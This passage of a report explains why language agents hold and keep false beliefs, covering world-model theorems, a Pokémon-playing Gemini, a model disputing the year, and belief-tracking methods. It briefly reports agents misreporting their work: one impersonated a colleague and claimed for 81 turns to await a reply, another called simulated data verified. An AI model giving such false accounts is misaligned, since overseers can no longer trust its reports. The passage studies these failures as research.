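Success in long tasks is informative because, for any failure rate below 100%, the largest possible error in the agent's model shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) must still have a fairly accurate model if it keeps this up for goals of depth 501. For P = 0.5, the largest possible error is again 0.10.

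Richens and colleagues present this as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting. Their theorem implies that any agent trained to handle a wide range of long goals must have learned how its environment works. If an agent has completed thousands of long and varied projects, a belief that many of them depended on is probably close to the truth.

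The guarantee covers only what the agent is competent at. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, proved a related result for agents with a limited set of skills, such as a robot arm that can pick up and place blocks. These agents must contain a partial world model, which predicts what happens when they use those skills. Their success doesn't require accurate beliefs about anything else. Similarly, years of handling five-digit invoices would not guarantee that an agent has accurate beliefs about six-digit ones.

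### What the theorems leave out

The first theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent sees its current state in full, and that it can get from any state to any other. Language agents rarely work under these conditions. Software and invoice numbers change. Gemini's agent couldn't see the folder next to the one it was working in. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't go back to the earlier state. This undermines the proof, which depends on the agent returning to the same situation and trying the same action many times.

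The theorem also assumes competence across a whole class of goals, but a company usually measures success on the tasks it assigns. Processing hundreds of similar invoices tests only a very small sample of the possible goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the restrictions. One was the assumption by Richens and colleagues that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, whereas language models usually choose with some randomness. The result still holds for agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below 50%, but the guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and goals of depth 49, the largest possible error rises from about 0.10 to about 0.19.

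The other extension covers agents that can't see the whole state. The guarantee still holds, but only because the goals refer to the real state of the world, so an agent might achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, Cifuentes points out, even a perfect agent need not know what the world behind its observations is like. Similarly, a coding agent whose task ends when the screen shows that all tests have passed needs to know what makes that message appear, which may be much less than what makes the program work.

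Both versions also lack a time limit. In the proof for partly hidden environments, the best strategy after the first action is to wander at random until the right situation comes up. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. Most language agents have to finish within a set number of steps or a budget.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Even an agent with accurate beliefs about everything it has tried can be unpredictable elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how much an observer can infer about such an agent. They assume that the agent chooses the best option according to its internal model of cause and effect, and that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed it.

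Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The results so far, worked out from the paper's figures, are as follows:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Not controlled | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that controls their blood pressure. An observer can't be sure that the AI will choose treatment B, even though it looks like the obvious choice. Among the 40% whose blood pressure was already controlled, B succeeds more often, which adds 0.4 × (100% − 50%) = 20 percentage points to its overall success rate. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is controlled. They may differ from the first group in other ways, such as fitness, so they might not respond the same way.

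The AI might believe that B would cure all of these patients and A none of them, or the reverse. The advantage it sees in B could therefore be anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = 80 points. Since the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

With enough coverage, the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. If 90% of the patients had already had controlled blood pressure, with the same success rates in that group, B would have a measured advantage of 45 points, and the unseen cases could reduce it by at most 10. In this example, an observer can rule out a treatment only when its measured disadvantage is larger than the share of patients whose response nobody has seen.

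Allowing for small errors in the AI's beliefs widens the range. One such allowance moves the lower end from −40 to −55 points. If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed but nobody knows how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Observing the AI in several different environments narrows the range again.

Some beliefs are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues show that we can never tell from an AI's past behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient would have had the same outcome had they belonged to a different group. This belief is about a situation that never happened, and every pattern of behaviour is compatible with the AI holding it.

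### Motives are easier to read than beliefs

A simulation in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2026) gives a rough idea of how this ambiguity affects a monitoring program. Llama 3.1 8B played characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". The researchers trained classifiers to identify both from the characters' actions.

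The classifiers identified the motive 98–100% of the time, but the moral outlook only 34.0% of the time (guessing would give 11%). A character that wants wealth keeps picking up valuable things, but one that helps a stranger may do so out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep the world in balance, and the action looks the same in each case.

Starace and Soule call these outlooks "belief systems", but the outlooks are values, so the 34.0% doesn't measure how well anyone could infer a factual belief, such as whether a folder exists. They also leave open whether a better classifier would score higher. On characters played by three other models, the same classifiers' accuracy fell to 59–64% for motives and 11–22% for moral outlooks. A monitor that infers an agent's motives almost perfectly may therefore fail when the model changes.

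### Beliefs that nobody has a reason to test

In a self-confirming equilibrium, players can keep false beliefs because they never see evidence against them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. Players can still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, and they don't find out because nobody acts differently.

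In a later paper, *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give a worked example in which an international agency advises two countries on whether to grant monopolies, such as patents, to a foreign investor. The investor has two units to invest. Each unit creates a total benefit of 3 in a country that grants a monopoly and 4 in a country that requires competition, but the investor's share is larger under a monopoly.

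Nine times out of ten, both countries grant monopolies and receive one unit each. Otherwise, one country refuses and the investor puts both units into the other. From these results, the agency calculates that granting a monopoly yields 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3 on average and that refusing yields nothing. It therefore recommends monopolies everywhere. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest and each would gain 4, but the agency never sees this outcome because it never recommends that both refuse.

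Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with a false belief that makes a bad policy look good. A government that acts on such a belief will see the policy fail and can correct its mistake. Similarly, an agent that wrongly believes a search tool works will probably find out when it uses the tool, but one that wrongly believes the tool is broken will avoid it, and may keep finishing its tasks by slower methods without ever learning that the tool works.

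*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) extends the theory to players who worry that their picture of the world is wrong. The problem remains, because these players have no experience of untried actions and still have to judge them by beliefs they formed from tried ones.

The comparison with language agents is loose, because the economic theory describes players who learn over many rounds, while many agents start each session afresh. But the people who run an agent learn from its record. If they give it more of the tasks it succeeds at and fewer of those it fails, they will see fewer and fewer results that could contradict its false beliefs.

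### Changing the test

A tester can make goals longer so that later steps depend on earlier beliefs. For the invoice program, the tester could simulate two years of business, with new invoices, late payments and corrections, instead of replaying this year's payments. Length alone adds little, because a hundred more five-digit invoices would test the same beliefs.

Forcing the agent off its usual path tests beliefs it would otherwise never act on, as the detours did for the taxi models. Disabling an agent's preferred tool, for example, would make it try the one it wrongly believes to be broken. One forced step may not be enough. Fudenberg and Levine report that patient players will experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what lies one step off their usual path, but that those about two or more steps away can persist. A tester should therefore let the agent continue from the unfamiliar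 situation before judging the result.

Rare events need deliberate tests. If an event occurs in 1% of cases, a tester needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but can include a rare input, such as a six-digit invoice number, in the first test. Thinking of the event beforehand is difficult, particularly if the tester shares the agent's assumption. Records of past failures in similar programs can suggest events to test.

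Asking about untried actions takes even less work, and for some actions, such as deleting a live database, it is the only safe option. A tester could ask the agent what its program would do with invoice 100001, or how it knows that the numbers have five digits. The agent's answer may not match what it would do, so the tester should also run the case where possible. If the agent replies that invoice numbers stop at 99999, the tester can check the manual for the company's accounting software instead of waiting until next spring.

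## Long agent tasks: false beliefs that survive contrary evidence

An agent can keep a false belief through a short task because nothing in the task contradicts it. A longer task gives the agent more chances to meet contrary evidence, but this helps only if the agent then revises the belief. In 2025, two of Google's models kept false beliefs despite plenty of contrary evidence, one for many hours of a video game and the other throughout an argument about what year it was.

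### Looking for tea in the wrong game

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue on a livestream run by an independent developer, Joel Zhang. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes its mistakes. In the original games, Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the originals. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

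Gemini's beliefs about the game's current state may all have been correct, including where it was, what it was carrying and that the guard was thirsty. But it held a false general belief about the rules, which it had carried over from a nearly identical game where that belief was true.

Each failed search was evidence against that belief, but only weak evidence, because an item that isn't in one building may be in the next. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the tea exists, and has searched 95% of the places where it could be. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it exists is still

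(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 83%.

An agent that starts at 100% will stay there however long it searches, because the second term in the denominator is then zero.

The agent's own notes made the problem worse. A full playthrough is too long to keep in the model's input, so the agent worked partly from goals and summaries it had written earlier. Google uses the term "context poisoning" for the spread of false statements about the game through these notes. The agent may then pursue an impossible goal, and the false statements can take a very long time to clear out. In one case, the model planned to walk in and out of a house to try to get the guard to move.

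For a second playthrough, Zhang told the model to act like a new player and disregard its prior knowledge of events and item locations. According to Google, this prevented some of the confusion with other games but may also have deprived the model of useful knowledge. The instruction had to cover all of the model's prior knowledge because the model couldn't identify which parts came from the wrong game.

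### Arguing about the year

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 shortly before its release. He wrote on X that the model's replies denied it was 2025, even after he showed it articles and images from that year. The replies called this evidence fake, accused him of making it with AI, and cited tiny details in real image search results as signs of forgery.

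Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news and accepted that he was right. TechCrunch's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025, and hilarity ensued* (2025) reports that the model also apologised for "gaslighting" him, and that its training data ended in 2024.

This was one conversation, and Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version of the model with outdated instructions, so it doesn't show how the released model behaves. A model without a clock has good reason to be unsure of the date. Since companies usually release models months after the training data ends, the model has little reason to be certain that it is still the same year.

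The model's reaction to the articles is easier to understand as a calculation. Suppose it gives 2025 a probability of 1%. It also thinks that, if the year were 2024, there would be a one-in-five chance of the user trying to trick it with a fake article. After the first article, the probability of 2025 is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 5%.

More articles hardly help, because a user who faked one would probably fake the rest. Search results are stronger evidence because the user doesn't control the search tool. If the model assigns a one-in-10,000 chance to the search results being false, the same calculation gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or about 99%. The numbers are invented, but they show why one search could change the model's belief when many articles had not.

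### Notes that come back as evidence

An agent can also become more confident without new evidence by reading its own words. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues described the underlying problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). They studied models that learn to predict the next item in a record of what someone did and saw. In such records, a person's action is a clue to what that person knew.

In one example from Ortega and colleagues, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Without the expert, the model has to guess, so its chance of finding the prize is 50%. But because the opened box always held the prize in training, the model treats its own guess like the expert's choice and predicts a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

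Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The model updates its belief as if an expert had acted:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is correct when an expert chose the action, because the expert's choice carries information about θ. The model's own action gives it no new information, so the model should leave that factor out and update only on its observations.

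An agent's notes could have the same effect. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the guard wants tea and writes "the guard wants tea" in its summary. Suppose people in its training data were nine times as likely to write such a sentence when it was true as when it was false. If the agent later reads the note as if someone else had written it, its confidence rises to 93%. If it copies the sentence into its goals and reads the copy in the same way, its confidence reaches 99%.

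Now the agent sees something that is five times as likely if the guard doesn't want tea. Its confidence would have dropped from 60% to 23% without the notes, but with them it drops only to 96%.

Google's account of Pokémon fits this mechanism but doesn't test it. Today's agents also learn partly by trial and error, which may teach them to give their own notes less weight. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe a similar problem in agents that plan by imagining the results of their actions. An invented detail can persist and affect later decisions. Having a small separate model predict the results instead reduced the spread of such errors on four planning benchmarks.

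### Evidence that agents had and did not use

An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex's reply.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a study of 95 other failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. Claude read each run in full, found where the error first appeared, and noted whether anything contradicted it before the run failed. The error typically appeared about a fifth of the way through the run.

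In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained contrary evidence before the failure. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 the agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem didn't help the agents much either. They responded to one in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop.

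These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the study covered only failures and so excluded agents that used the evidence and recovered. No human checked Claude's labels. In about 16 runs, a content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding program supplied the final answer, so those agents may have lost their chance to correct the error.

### Why "false assumptions" look rare

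Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measured how failures change as tasks get longer. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both now well behind the best models, on tasks involving websites, command lines, databases and simulated robot arms. They lengthened the tasks by adding steps or joining several tasks. On the robot arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest to 7% on the longest.

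A language model then sorted 1,995 failed runs into seven categories. One was "false assumption", in which an agent treats a familiar pattern as a universal fact without checking it. For example, an agent told to put a block in a bowl of a different colour assumed that the task was the more common matching version and put a red block in a red bowl, much as Gemini applied the rules of the more recent Pokémon games. Another agent mistook "126 records found" on a page about products for the number of customer reviews.

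On website tasks, false assumptions made up 5.4% of Claude's failures and 1.4% of GPT's. On database tasks, they made up 7.5% of GPT's failures, or four of 53. Planning errors were far more common, at 46.5% of all Claude's failures and 64.9% of GPT's.

The paper gives no overall share for false assumptions, and its totals for the broader group that covers false assumptions, forgetting and memory limits conflict. The figure is 27.5% of all failures in the main text, but the appendix gives 20.8% for GPT and 6.6% for Claude, which can't average to 27.5%.

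The low shares also depend on the categories, because "false assumption" covers only some of the failures that began with a false belief. If an agent thinks a failed command worked, the failure belongs under "environment". If it keeps building on an early mistake, the failure belongs under "history error accumulation". If a false belief leads to a bad plan, the failure may count as a planning error.

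### How long agents stay wrong

In the conference paper *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) tracked agents' errors step by step by reconstructing what each agent's log implied about the world and comparing it with the true state. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, they report an "escape probability" of 0.97 for wrong states and 0.82 for successful ones.

The high escape probability, 0.97, is evidence that wrong states didn't persist for long, but the paper doesn't define the period it covers. If 0.97 is the chance of leaving a wrong state at each step, a wrong state lasted about 1/0.97 ≈ 1.03 steps on average. If it is the chance of leaving at some point before the run ends, a wrong state could have lasted for most of the run. In either case, an agent that left one wrong state may have entered another.

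The result is plausible for beliefs about the current state of a household task. An agent that wrongly thinks a mug is in a drawer will discover the error when it opens the drawer. Similarly, the taxi model usually recovered its position within five moves. A general belief, such as a rule about what guards want, isn't regularly corrected in this way, so an agent could keep updating its location and inventory correctly while still holding a false rule.

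Other results in the paper show errors lasting longer. In puzzles, Song and Cai added up the error over each unbroken stretch in which the agent was wrong. The largest total grew from 7 to 490 as the tasks got longer, partly because a longer task allows a longer stretch.

They also measured how often agents take sensible steps based on a wrong overall picture. They scored each action as 1 if it was valid and 0 if not, then subtracted the accuracy of the agent's picture of the task, also scored from 0 to 1. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the gap was 0.857 when agents drew intermediate conclusions. The picture's average accuracy was therefore at most 0.143, since the validity score can't exceed 1. Some of the gap may reflect unfinished work, because the GAIA pictures were compared with a standard taken from the final answers.

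### Writing down beliefs with their uncertainty

If false beliefs spread through an agent's notes, one remedy is to make the notes record how certain each claim is. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, did this by splitting the agent into two models. One keeps a written list of beliefs, and the other chooses the actions. At each step:

1. The belief model receives the goal, its previous list and the latest observation.
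2. It writes a new list of short claims and gives each one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown.
3. The action model receives the goal, the new list and the latest observation, and chooses an action. It doesn't see the rest of the history.

The labels depend on the type of evidence. "Confirmed" is for something the agent has just observed, and "almost certain" is for something it observed earlier and has not seen contradicted. "Unlikely" is for a claim the agent has checked nearby without finding support, so it should eventually give the claim about the tea this label.

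The researchers trained the two models together. The action model earned a reward for completing the task. The belief model also earned rewards for correct claims, for using a range of labels and for keeping the list up to date. They calculated the last of these as

(new facts recorded / all new facts) × (1 − outdated claims / all claims).

If the model records three of four new facts and two of its ten claims are out of date, it scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The second factor penalises the model for keeping a claim that an observation has contradicted.

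They tested the method on three kinds of text adventure, using two small models. The table shows the average share of games completed.

| Version | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to act directly, with no written beliefs | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Full Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model not trained alongside the action model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
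| Same, but writing a plain summary instead of labelled claims | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The last two rows suggest that using labelled claims instead of a summary improves performance by about 11 or 12 percentage points. Training the belief model improves it even more. But the method doesn't always help. On cooking games, the larger model did better with no written beliefs (75.5%) than with them (69.0%).

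The labels were poorly calibrated. Singh and colleagues scored them by giving each label a probability, from 1 for "confirmed" down to 0 for "unknown". The Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. Assigning 50% to every claim would score 0.25, so the labels did worse than that even at the end, although Singh and colleagues describe the result as better than chance. Part of the problem is that the conversion treats "unknown" claims as certainly false, when the label should mean that there is no evidence. At first, 68% of the claims labeled "unknown" were true.

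The strongest labels were much more reliable. At least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true, and their share of the list grew from 21% to 52%. Still, if 5% are false and the errors are independent, a list with ten confirmed claims has about a 40% chance of including a false one. The action model has no indication that the claim is false, and it can't see the earlier observations that might contradict it.

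The belief model also reads its own previous list, so it could make the mistake that Ortega and colleagues described. The list covers only the agent's location, the exits, objects, inventory and progress, so it has no place for a rule about how the game works. The belief model could record that the agent hasn't found any tea without examining the belief that the guard wants tea.

### Checking beliefs and breaking loops

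Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, added a check on each new belief and an alarm for when the agent gets stuck. Their method, released in October 2026, needs no extra training:

1. The agent writes down what it believes about the relevant objects, with a source and a confidence for each claim. It also lists what it still has to learn or achieve, and picks one of these open items to work on.
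2. It acts, observes the result and drafts an updated set of beliefs.
3. A checker looks for claims in the draft that contradict each other or the evidence. The agent considers the objections and revises the draft.
4. A program calculates from the last few steps whether the agent is stuck.
5. If so, the program adds an instruction that depends on the pattern. It might tell the agent to stop repeating an action, break out of a cycle or return to the open item. It also asks for either new evidence or a real change in the situation.

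The program calculates a health score:

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of open items that have stayed open throughout the recent steps, S is the share of those steps without progress, and R measures how often the agent's beliefs return to an earlier state. The program calculates P separately for things to learn and things to achieve, and uses the larger value. If an agent's only open item is "get the tea", and four of its last five steps made no progress, then P = 1 and S = 0.8. If R is 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, low enough to suggest that the agent is stuck.

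The researchers tested the method with three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), office-style work with software tools (LOCA-Bench), software outages (RCA-100) and medical diagnosis (ClinDiag). The method beat all five alternatives on every benchmark with every model. The table shows the success rates for one model, Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Version | Household tasks | Office-style work | Software outages | Medical diagnosis |
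|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no written beliefs | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Best alternative method | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| Full method | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| Without the belief check | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| Without the alarm and redirection | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

Both the check and the alarm helped on every benchmark. Stronger models had less to gain on household tasks, where GLM-5.3 scored 97.0% with the method and 95.5% with the best alternative. The method also uses many more tokens. On software outages, Qwen used about five times as many as with the full history alone.

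These tests measured completed tasks, so they don't show how many confident errors the method corrected. The method's design suggests that it could miss three kinds of error.

The alarm depends on open items, so if the agent treats everything as settled, the program sets P to zero and the health score is a perfect 1. The Gemini agent that moved files to a missing folder could have got this score after its last move, even though a state check would have revealed the error.

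The checker runs on the same model as the agent, so it may share the false belief. In Karpathy's conversation, a checker would have had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim that the articles were fake. The model had already identified supposed signs of forgery, and a second copy might well have accepted them.

Redirection can also preserve the mistake, because Luo and colleagues keep the open item unchanged while the agent recovers. An agent stuck on "get the tea" would be told to stop repeating itself and make real progress towards getting the tea. If the tea doesn't exist, the agent might search new places more efficiently, but it still couldn't complete the item.

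A developer could change this last step to require the agent, after several failed recoveries, to list the assumptions behind the open item and check each against an outside source. A list of the items in Pokémon Blue would have ended the search for tea. Neither paper tests such a rule, and it would have to apply even to assumptions the agent rates as certain.
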